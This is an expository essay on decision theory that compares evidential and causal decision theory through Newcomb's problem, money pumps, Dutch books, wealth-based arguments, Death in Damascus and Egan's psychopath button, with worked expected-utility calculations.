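# Newcomb's Problem, Pascal's Mugging and Whether Expected-Utility Reasoners Can Be Exploited

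## Expected utility, Newcomb's problem and the money-pump test

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by the outcome's probability, then adds up the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rule's rivals, describes the rule as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is the pursuit of whatever ends one happens to have.

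Newcomb's problem and Pascal's mugging both challenge the rule of maximizing expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the prizes accordingly, and people who accept the rule disagree about which probabilities to use. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises, without evidence, a return so enormous that paying has the higher expected utility even if the chance that he is honest is minuscule. This tests how the rule handles very large utilities.

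Both stories suggest that someone who knows how an agent chooses the numbers in its expected-utility calculations might make money by offering the agent deals that it will accept at a loss. Decision theorists have long argued the reverse, that the agents a clever trader can exploit are the ones who don't maximize expected utility.

### A bet on the weather

A walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, gives utilities of 5 for staying dry while carrying an umbrella, 10 for staying dry without one, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

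The utilities carry more information than a ranking. Suppose she rates the same three outcomes at 4, 8 and 2. The order has not changed, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. The new utilities change how bad a soaking is compared with the nuisance of the umbrella. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

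Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. For simplicity, the calculations below count each dollar as one unit of utility, as is usual in discussions of Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

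William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969.

An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor has nearly always been right about such choices, and the agent knows all of this.

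| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and asked readers only to have "enormous confidence" in it. Schmidtz and Wright set the figure at 90% so that they could do calculations. Nozick also closed a loophole by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss.

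An agent who wants money has an argument for either choice. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so almost always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both boxes almost always leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the predictor has already acted, so whatever the opaque box holds, taking both brings in $1,000 more than taking it alone.

Martin Gardner introduced the problem to a wide public in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973, and Nozick agreed to go through the readers' letters. Gardner printed Nozick's report the next year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four held that such a predictor could not exist.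 Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

### Two ways to weight the outcomes

The argument for two boxes relies on dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an act that does better in every possible state of the world. This principle is reliable only if the states are independent of the acts. For example, a student might reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in either case she would have had more fun without studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her reasoning fails because studying affects her chance of passing.

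"Independent" has two meanings here, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which one to use. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this difference to distinguish two theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, so that learning which act the agent chose would not change anyone's estimate of the state. Causal decision theory (CDT) requires states that the acts do not influence. The student's states fail both tests. The states in Newcomb's problem pass only the causal test, because the choice is strong evidence about what is in the opaque box but has no effect on it.

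Nozick thought that what mattered was whether a choice can influence the facts its outcome depends on, and he used an invented case of inherited disease to show why. A man knows that his father is either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick found it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the man's career cannot change who his father is. But he cautioned that a clear case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it, and that whoever draws the parallel must also explain why the hard case seems harder.

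The evidential formula weights each outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

Here A is the act, the Sᵢ are the possible states, P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of a state given that the agent does A, and U is utility. For a predictor who is right 90% of the time the sums are:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

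The agent who follows EDT takes one box.

The causal formula has several versions. Robert Stalnaker suggested the idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972: replace the probability of the state given the act with the probability that, if the agent were to do the act, the state would obtain. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978. The version that Lewis published in 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside its relatives, is the simplest to use:

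EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent cannot influence which hypothesis is true, so their probabilities are the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. Let x be the agent's probability that the box is full.

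- One box: x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $0 = $1,000,000x
- Both boxes: x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = $1,000,000x + $1,000

Two-boxing is better than one-boxing by $1,000 for every value of x, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. This is called causal dominance, which means that one act does better than another in every state that the agent's choice cannot influence.

If p is the predictor's accuracy, EDT favours taking one box when p × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which simplifies to p > 0.5005. At 50% accuracy, the evidential totals are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, so EDT and CDT both favour taking two. At 51%, the totals are $510,000 and $491,000, and the theories disagree. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* found the same cutoff. The theories can therefore disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance,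 provided the gap between the prizes is large enough. The cutoff would be different for an agent whose utility is not proportional to money.

"Right 90% of the time" hides an ambiguity, which Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The evidential sums need the probability of the prediction given the choice. A track record might instead report the probability of the choice given the prediction, and the two can differ widely. Imagine 100 people, of whom the predictor expects 10 to take one box and 90 to take both, and suppose that nine in ten of each group do as expected. Nine of the first group take one box, and so do nine of the second. Half of all the one-boxers then find nothing, although the predictor was right about 90 people out of 100. (EDT would still favour one box here, by a smaller margin.)

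Causal decision theorists argue for taking both boxes with an example that also appears in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A trustworthy friend has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent richer. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can work out her advice without looking at her, or even having such a friend. One-boxers can accept all of this and still point out that agents who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000.

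The causal verdict depends on being nearly certain that the choice has no influence on what is in the box. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that, but only one if they could not rule influence out. Lewis's formula can represent this doubt as a third dependency hypothesis, on which the contents of the box follow the choice, so that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Taking one box is better by $999,000 if this hypothesis is true and worse by $1,000 if it is false, so an agent who gives it a probability above one in a thousand should take one box on purely causal grounds. Some people who would take one box may simply doubt that their choice has no influence.

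The same structure can arise without a predictor. Two prisoners who think alike sit in separate cells. If both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing causally dominates, since it shortens the prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so CDT favours it. But suppose each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. The expected sentence, conditional on the choice, is then four years for confessing (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) and 2.4 years for silence (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8), so EDT favours silence. Updateless and functional decision theories are a later response to cases like these. They rank whole policies or the outputs of a decision procedure, whereas EDT and CDT rank single acts.

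### Money pumps and Dutch books

The best-known argument for following the expected-utility rule is that a trader could take advantage of anyone who broke it.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the first money-pump example, from 1955. A dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a small cut in pay. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay over two steps is too large to ignore, so his preferences form a cycle. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and nothing in his preferences prevents the dean from repeating the trades.

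A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, in which an agent's own preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the whole set-up from the start, because losing to a trader who has private information need not be a sign of irrationality. But an agent who knows the set-up can look ahead, and then the dean's scheme fails. The candidate sees that if he ever holds B, he will pay to swap it for A and end up with A less some money. He prefers C to that, so he makes the first swap and refuses the second, and he has not paid for anything he could have kept.

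Gustafsson replies by revising the scheme so that the payment comes first. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A and leave, for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A. If he refuses that too, the dean will finally offer C in exchange for A. The scheme relies on the candidate's foresight, because he decides by reasoning backwards from the last offer. There he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the first offer he is choosing between A less $20 and B, and he pays because he prefers A to B by more than $20. If he had turned down all three offers, he would have kept A for nothing.

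A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. It exploits inconsistent beliefs, as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose the walker is 60% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it will not. She regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents as a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

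The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and sets out the two theorems behind it. The first says that if an agent's betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. The converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955, says that no such set exists if the odds obey those laws. Without the converse, the argument would have little force, because changing one's beliefs to obey the laws might not prevent a sure loss. Even with it, an agent whose beliefs break the laws may avoid the loss, since she may never meet a bookmaker or may refuse to bet. Ramsey took the sure loss as a sign that the beliefs are inconsistent.

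In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, usually listed as four, behaves as if it had a utility for each outcome and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes one at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third (transitivity). Mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). For any three lotteries in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Anyone who breaks the expected-utility rule must break at least one of these conditions, so a defender of the rule can try to build a money pump against each violation. Gustafsson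 finds the pumps compelling for the first three conditions, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

This defence is limited. Gustafsson's main argument concerns gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets. The defence also doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries take probabilities as given, while the two camps disagree about how to assign a probability to the million being in the opaque box. James Joyce proved a more general theorem in 1999 that yields either the evidential or the causal formula, depending on how one interprets its probabilities. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can each satisfy their own version of the conditions, and the classic money pumps were not designed to test whether a trader who is also a good predictor could exploit them.

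## When losing money shows a fault in a decision theory

David Lewis, who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, reported in 1981 that one-boxers liked to ask people like him, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Behind the taunt is an argument that CDT must be wrong because its followers end up poor. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set it out step by step in 2012, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats their version before attacking it:

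1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings in more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that the rational choice is to take one box. A follower of CDT can accept all four statements and still reject that conclusion by denying that the choice with the lower average return must be irrational.

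Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against a version of the argument that assumes its conclusion. That version compares expected returns, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two. Those figures come from EDT's own formula, so anyone who says that rational people maximize them has already sided with EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't, though causal decision theorists explain the difference in another way.

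### Blue eyes and full boxes

Wells illustrates it with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box is filled according to the agent's apparent eye color, not a prediction. An observer who rarely misjudges eye color looked at the agent yesterday. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judged that the agent had blue eyes, and otherwise left it empty.

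Two people face Bluecomb every month. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is far richer, yet he leaves $1,000 on the table every month, while Green gets everything that was there for him to take. If blue-eyed people generally took one box, a theory that recommended one-boxing in Bluecomb would have rich followers and would still be giving bad advice. (EDT doesn't recommend it. Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so his choice tells him nothing new about the box.)

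Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property usually find a full box, and people without it usually find an empty one. Wells concludes that one-boxers are richer because they had better opportunities. Gibbard and Harper had already made this reply in 1978.

Two-boxers who left with $1,000 can reply that they never had an opportunity to make more. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" and argues that many philosophers can't consistently use it. In a Frankfurt case, someone does something of her own accord, while a hidden party stands ready to make her do it if she wavers. Philosophers who rely on these cases usually say that she had no opportunity to act otherwise, and Ahmed argues that anyone who grants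 this must give up the opportunity defence. One-boxers can also object that rewarding eye colour is a poor comparison, because the predictor rewards a tendency to choose in a certain way, and a decision theory is supposed to tell people how to choose.

Wells thinks wealth is sometimes relevant. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and people can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Both groups have the same chance of finding the check, so the difference in wealth reflects the quality of their choices. Wells added a predictor to this example to build a problem in which, he says, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite equal opportunities. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that EDT's followers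 do at least as well once the problem is properly specified.

### A game in which followers of EDT do worse

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that any decision theory earns less than some rival in a problem that pays people simply for using the rival. If a millionaire gave money only to followers of CDT, their wealth would not show that CDT was right.

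Weatherson's example is harder to dismiss, because the payoffs don't mention anyone's theory. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only the agent sees it. The agent then announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed, trying to get it right. These are the agent's payoffs, in units of utility:

| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
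|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the predictor forecasts the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would announce after heads and after tails, and it is almost never wrong. If it expects the same announcement either way, the announcement carries no information about the coin, so the predictor guesses at random. It also guesses at random if the agent makes an announcement it did not forecast for either outcome.

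After heads, every theory recommends "Up", which pays at least 40 when "Down" pays nothing. The predictor knows this. After tails, the agent's expected payoff depends on the forecast:

| Announcement after tails | Predictor expected "Up" | Predictor expected "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

If the predictor expected "Up" after both heads and tails, it guesses at random regardless of what it hears. "Up" is then worth the average of 40 and 28, and "Down" the average of 0 and 44. If it expected "Up" after heads and "Down" after tails, it takes "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails, so "Up" pays 40 and "Down" pays 44.

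A follower of EDT assumes that the forecast almost certainly matches their choice, so they compare 34 with 44 and choose "Down". They get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Neither announcement causally dominates the other, since "Up" is better against one forecast and "Down" against the other. Causal decision theorists disagree about such cases. Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would follow EDT here. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco would permit either announcement, and James Joyce would let the answer depend on what the agent initially expects to do. Dmitri Gallow and several others would, in effect, add up each row and choose the larger total. "Up" totals 34 + 40 = 74 and "Down" totals 22 + 44 = 66, so a follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up". The predictor then always has to guess, and the average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

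So a follower of EDT who takes the winnings in Newcomb's problem as proof of the theory should take this result as a refutation. The result doesn't establish Gallow's theory, because that theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and earns less there.

Weatherson then replaces the payoff of 400 with x. Gallow's theory now averages (108 + x) / 4, which is more than EDT's 42 only when x is above 60. When x is 50, it averages 39.5. But x can be won only after heads, where the two theories agree, and they disagree only about what to do after tails. The argument from wealth can therefore favour either theory depending on a payoff that is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about.

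This happens because the argument is about which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game, while a follower of EDT considers only which act is best now, given what they have learned. Before the flip, they would rather commit to saying "Up" both times, but after seeing tails they prefer "Down". Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently argue from wealth, and suspects that the same is true of any theory on which only the outcomes still open to the agent matter. He allows that theories that reject this restriction, such as functional decision theory, could still use the argument.

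### What makes a loss telling

Nobody in these two problems becomes poorer by playing. The two-boxer gains $1,000 and the follower of EDT gains 42 on average in Weatherson's game, though both miss out on more. An adversary would also struggle to make money from Newcomb's problem, because a follower of CDT who expects an empty box won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for voluntary losses, in which the agent gives up money although it could have declined and lost nothing. They think such losses matter more in practice. Someone who expects never to meet Newcomb's predictor can ignore the missed million, but other people have a reason to set up a scheme that takes money from followers of CDT.

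Oesterheld and Conitzer also require, as Gustafsson does for money pumps, that the agent know all the rules in advance and that the other party have no better information. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) points out that the second condition is awkward for Dutch books. The bookie must know the agent's probabilities to design the bets, so the agent must know them too, and people are often unsure how strongly they believe something. A predictor who sells boxes she has filled also seems to violate the second condition, because she knows what is inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and pass them to a seller who never looks inside.

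It also matters whether the loss is certain. EDT and CDT calculate expectations differently, so a deal can have an expected loss under one theory but not the other. An example is Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, where a seller puts money in the boxes she predicts the buyer won't choose. A loss that occurs however things turn out counts as a loss under both theories.

Even a certain loss may not show that anyone chose badly, as Schwarz (2008) argues in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* with a game for two clones. Each clone has a box, and both boxes contain $60 if a fair coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A player who opens a full box keeps the $60, but each player pays $40 for every empty box that either of them opens. Whatever her clone does, opening her own box adds 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $40 = $10 to a player's expected payoff, so CDT recommends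 it. Each can also pay $65 for a ticket that returns $140 if the boxes are empty, which is a good bet because the coin is fair. If both players open their boxes and buy tickets, each loses $5 however the coin landed.

Two clones who follow CDT both open their boxes and buy the ticket. If the coin lands heads, each gains $60 from the boxes and loses $65 on the ticket. If it lands tails, each pays $80 for the two empty boxes and makes $75 on the ticket. Each loses $5 either way. Clones who follow EDT leave their boxes shut and buy the ticket, which gains them $5 on average.

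Schwarz still sides with CDT. If one clone had bought the ticket but left her box shut while the other opened hers, the first would have faced an average loss of $15. Refusing to play wouldn't have protected her, because she would still owe $40 if the other clone opened an empty box. On a causal view her loss isn't voluntary, because she controls only one of the two choices that produce it.

### Losses spread over several choices

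Some philosophers say the same about a single person who makes choices at different times. She can't make Tuesday's decision on Monday, any more than one clone can make the other's. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend versions of this view, which is known as time-slice rationality. It holds that the basic requirements of rationality apply only to a person at a single moment. Hedden argues that a person's options at any time are only the decisions she can make then, so a series of choices is not an option and can't be an irrational one. If each decision was reasonable when she made it, she has done nothing irrational, even if the series was certain to cost her money.

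Hedden supports this with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A twenty-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be a fervent rightist by sixty, when he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to the left. At sixty he will be free to give the other $50,000 to the right and will want to. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep the money than make both gifts. Still, each gift makes sense to him at the time, and few people would say that changing one's politics is irrational.

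A bookie can also make a sure profit from two people who merely disagree. If Ann is 60% confident of rain and Ben is 40% confident, the bookie can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from Ben for 45 cents and sell it to Ann for 55. He makes 10 cents whatever the weather. On the time-slice view, someone who changes her mind between Monday and Tuesday is in the same position as Ann and Ben.

This reply would also protect people with cyclic preferences. The candidate with foresight escaped the dean's first scheme because refusing a swap ended the dealing. Rabinowicz considers a more persistent trader, who repeats any offer the agent refuses. Suppose the dean does this and makes three offers in all. The candidate ends up with A if he accepts none, C less $20 if he accepts one, B less $40 if he accepts two, and A less $60 if he accepts all three.

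At the last offer the candidate will swap whatever he holds, because he prefers what he would get even after paying. Knowing this, he will also swap at the second offer. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between three swaps, which leave him with A less $60, and two, which leave him with B less $40. He prefers the former, so he pays $60 for the contract he already had, even though he could foresee this from the start.

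Isaac Levi denied that a case like this shows any irrationality. He argued that at the first offer, the candidate can't choose to refuse all three, because he can only predict what he will do later. So he never picks an option that is worse than another available one. Levi said such people are merely "taxed" for their preferences. Rabinowicz replied with a version in which the candidate could settle all his answers at the outset and stick to them, but instead decides on each offer as it comes. In this version he could have chosen to refuse all three, and he still loses the $60.

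Rabinowicz adds that ordinary Dutch books need a similar assumption, since the walker would have refused her two weather tickets if she had considered them together. She could also offer the excuse that she made her choices separately, but he thinks it is weaker in her case because both tickets were in front of her at once, whereas planning far ahead is often difficult. He treats exploitation arguments as advice that if people are going to decide things one at a time, they should have preferences and beliefs that make it safe to do so.

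Anyone who accepts the time-slice reply must also give up Gustafsson's defence of expected utility. His money pumps work through a series of choices, and on that reply, losses from such a series never show irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it "odd" to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility but reject them when they count against CDT.

Hedden accepts this consequence, and thinks that cyclic preferences are irrational for a different reason. If there is more reason to want A than B, and more reason to want B than C, then there can't be more reason to want C than A. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, also shows the fault without appealing to a trader, since a person with cyclic preferences who must choose among all three contracts will prefer another whichever one he picks. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects both kinds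 of exploitation argument, partly because a bad series of bets may reveal a fault in how someone acts on her beliefs rather than in the beliefs themselves. Similarly, if a man ate only mud and leaves for a week whenever he fell in love, that wouldn't show that falling in love was irrational.

The time-slice reply doesn't help against a loss that comes from a single choice. But the Adversarial Offer, which involves only one choice, guarantees a loss only if the seller predicts perfectly. If the seller is less accurate, Oesterheld and Conitzer have to add an earlier choice to make the loss certain. A defender of CDT can dispute the expected loss in the one-choice scheme and use the time-slice reply against the two-choice scheme, but then can't also use money pumps to defend expected utility.

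## Why causal decision theory gives unstable advice in Death in Damascus

The seller in the Adversarial Offer puts money in any box she expects the buyer not to choose. Decision theorists have discussed a similar predicament since *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) described a man who met Death in Damascus.

Death has an appointment book that gives a time and place for each person. He tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will die only if he and Death are in the same city. Death chose the city yesterday by predicting where the man would be, and he can't change it. His predictions are extremely reliable, and the man knows all this.

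In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) consider a version in which Death is never wrong, the man values his life at $1,000, and the journey to Aleppo costs $1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

EDT advises him to stay, because he will die wherever he goes and staying saves the dollar. Functional decision theory gives the same advice. CDT is harder to apply. Neither city causally dominates the other, so the man needs a probability for each of Death's possible locations.

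### How the advice undermines itself

Let a be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. Since Death is never wrong, a is also his probability that Death is there. The man can't influence where Death is, so CDT uses this same probability to evaluate both options:

- Stay: $1,000 × a
- Flee: $999 × (1 − a) − $1 × a = $999 − $1,000a

Fleeing is therefore better than staying by $999 − $2,000a. If the man thinks he has a 10% chance of fleeing, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. If he thinks he has a 90% chance of fleeing, staying is worth $900 and fleeing is worth $99. The two options are equally good when a is 0.4995. CDT favours fleeing below that value and staying above it, so the more confident he is that he will choose one city, the better the other looks.

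This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's expectations about her own choice affect how much she expects to win but not which option CDT favours.

With these payoffs, causal decision theory's advice reverses as the man changes his mind whenever Death's predictions are right more than 50.05% of the time.

### Ratifiability and equilibrium

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed that people should choose by the preferences they expect to have once they have decided. In the causal version of this idea, an act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure she will choose it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but taking one box is not, because an agent who is sure she will take one box expects it to be full and sees that she could get an extra $1,000 by taking both.

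Neither city passes. Gibbard and Harper accepted this result and thought it was correct, but it leaves the man without advice.

He might do better with a coin that sends him to Aleppo with probability 0.4995. Once he has decided to use it, he has no reason to prefer either city. A coin with a 40% chance of sending him to Aleppo wouldn't work, because he would then think Death was probably in Damascus and would rather go to Aleppo without tossing it.

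James Joyce reaches the same balance point without a coin, using a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed. Suppose the man starts out 90% confident that he will stay. He calculates that fleeing is worth $899 and staying $100. He expects to do what looks best, so this result is evidence that he will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. He raises both probabilities a little and calculates again. Fleeing still looks better, but by less. He continues until he reaches a deliberational equilibrium, where another calculation would change nothing. At that point he is 50.05% confident of staying, and both options are worth $499.50.

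Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, also stresses that deliberation can change course when the only new information comes from the deliberation itself. Armendt finds instability fascinating but doesn't think it is a problem for CDT.

The man still has to go to one of the cities, and causal decision theorists disagree about what equilibrium implies he should do. Joyce would let him pick either city. Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what he should believe when he finishes deliberating. William Harper would permit only the random mixture. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* quotes Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device".

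None of this helps if Death can also predict how the man will break the tie. About half the time, the man will pay $1 to travel to the city where Death is waiting. Levinstein and Soares ask why anyone would pay when they don't have to. A causal decision theorist can answer that the man would have lived if he had stayed. But the seller of the journey still gets $1, and the man gains nothing. By EDT's calculation, the man loses about 50 cents on average, while by CDT's he loses nothing on average, because at equilibrium the journey is worth exactly its price.

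### The psychopath button

The two cities are almost equally good, so perhaps it doesn't matter much that CDT can't choose between them. Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007) is different because one option seems clearly foolish. A woman can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live among them than die. She is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

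The following payoffs are illustrative:

| | She is a psychopath | She is not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that pressing would make her 95% confident that she is a psychopath, and not pressing would make her 5% confident. If she is sure that she won't press, CDT values pressing at 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5, which is more than the 0 she gets from not pressing. But the expected utility conditional on pressing is 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85. Egan objected that CDT recommends an act that will almost certainly kill her.

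Schwarz replies that a rational follower of CDT wouldn't decide to press. As she became inclined to press, she would start to suspect she was a psychopath and end up undecided. With these payoffs, pressing and not pressing are equally good when she thinks there is a 10% chance she is a psychopath. She reaches that point when she thinks there is a 5% to 6% chance she will press. Levinstein and Soares grant that this is close to the right answer.

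They think another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, is worse for CDT. An agent can shoot at a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth -30 because the despot takes revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Shooting and not shooting are equally good when the agent thinks she has a 25% chance of having the lesion.

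Now suppose that almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost everyone who doesn't shoot lacks it. At equilibrium, followers of CDT shoot about a quarter of the time and nearly always miss. Their average payoff is −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0.

This may not be a new problem for CDT. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that Egan's button is not a counterexample, given what causal decision theorists already accept in Newcomb problems. Even Ahmed (2010), a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the theory, Egan's cases don't either.

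Solomon suggests in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that risk aversion could make the button less troubling for CDT. Someone who dislikes risk has an extra reason to leave the button alone. Risk aversion doesn't help the man in Damascus, who has no safe option.

### Paying for a coin toss

Ahmed's Dicing with Death (2014) gives the man a way to improve his chances. Travel is now free, survival is worth 10, and death is worth 0. For a small fee, d, a merchant will toss a fair coin that decides where the man goes. Death can predict whether the man will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. If the man chooses a city himself, Death will be there.

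| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the toss (average) | 5 − d | 5 − d |

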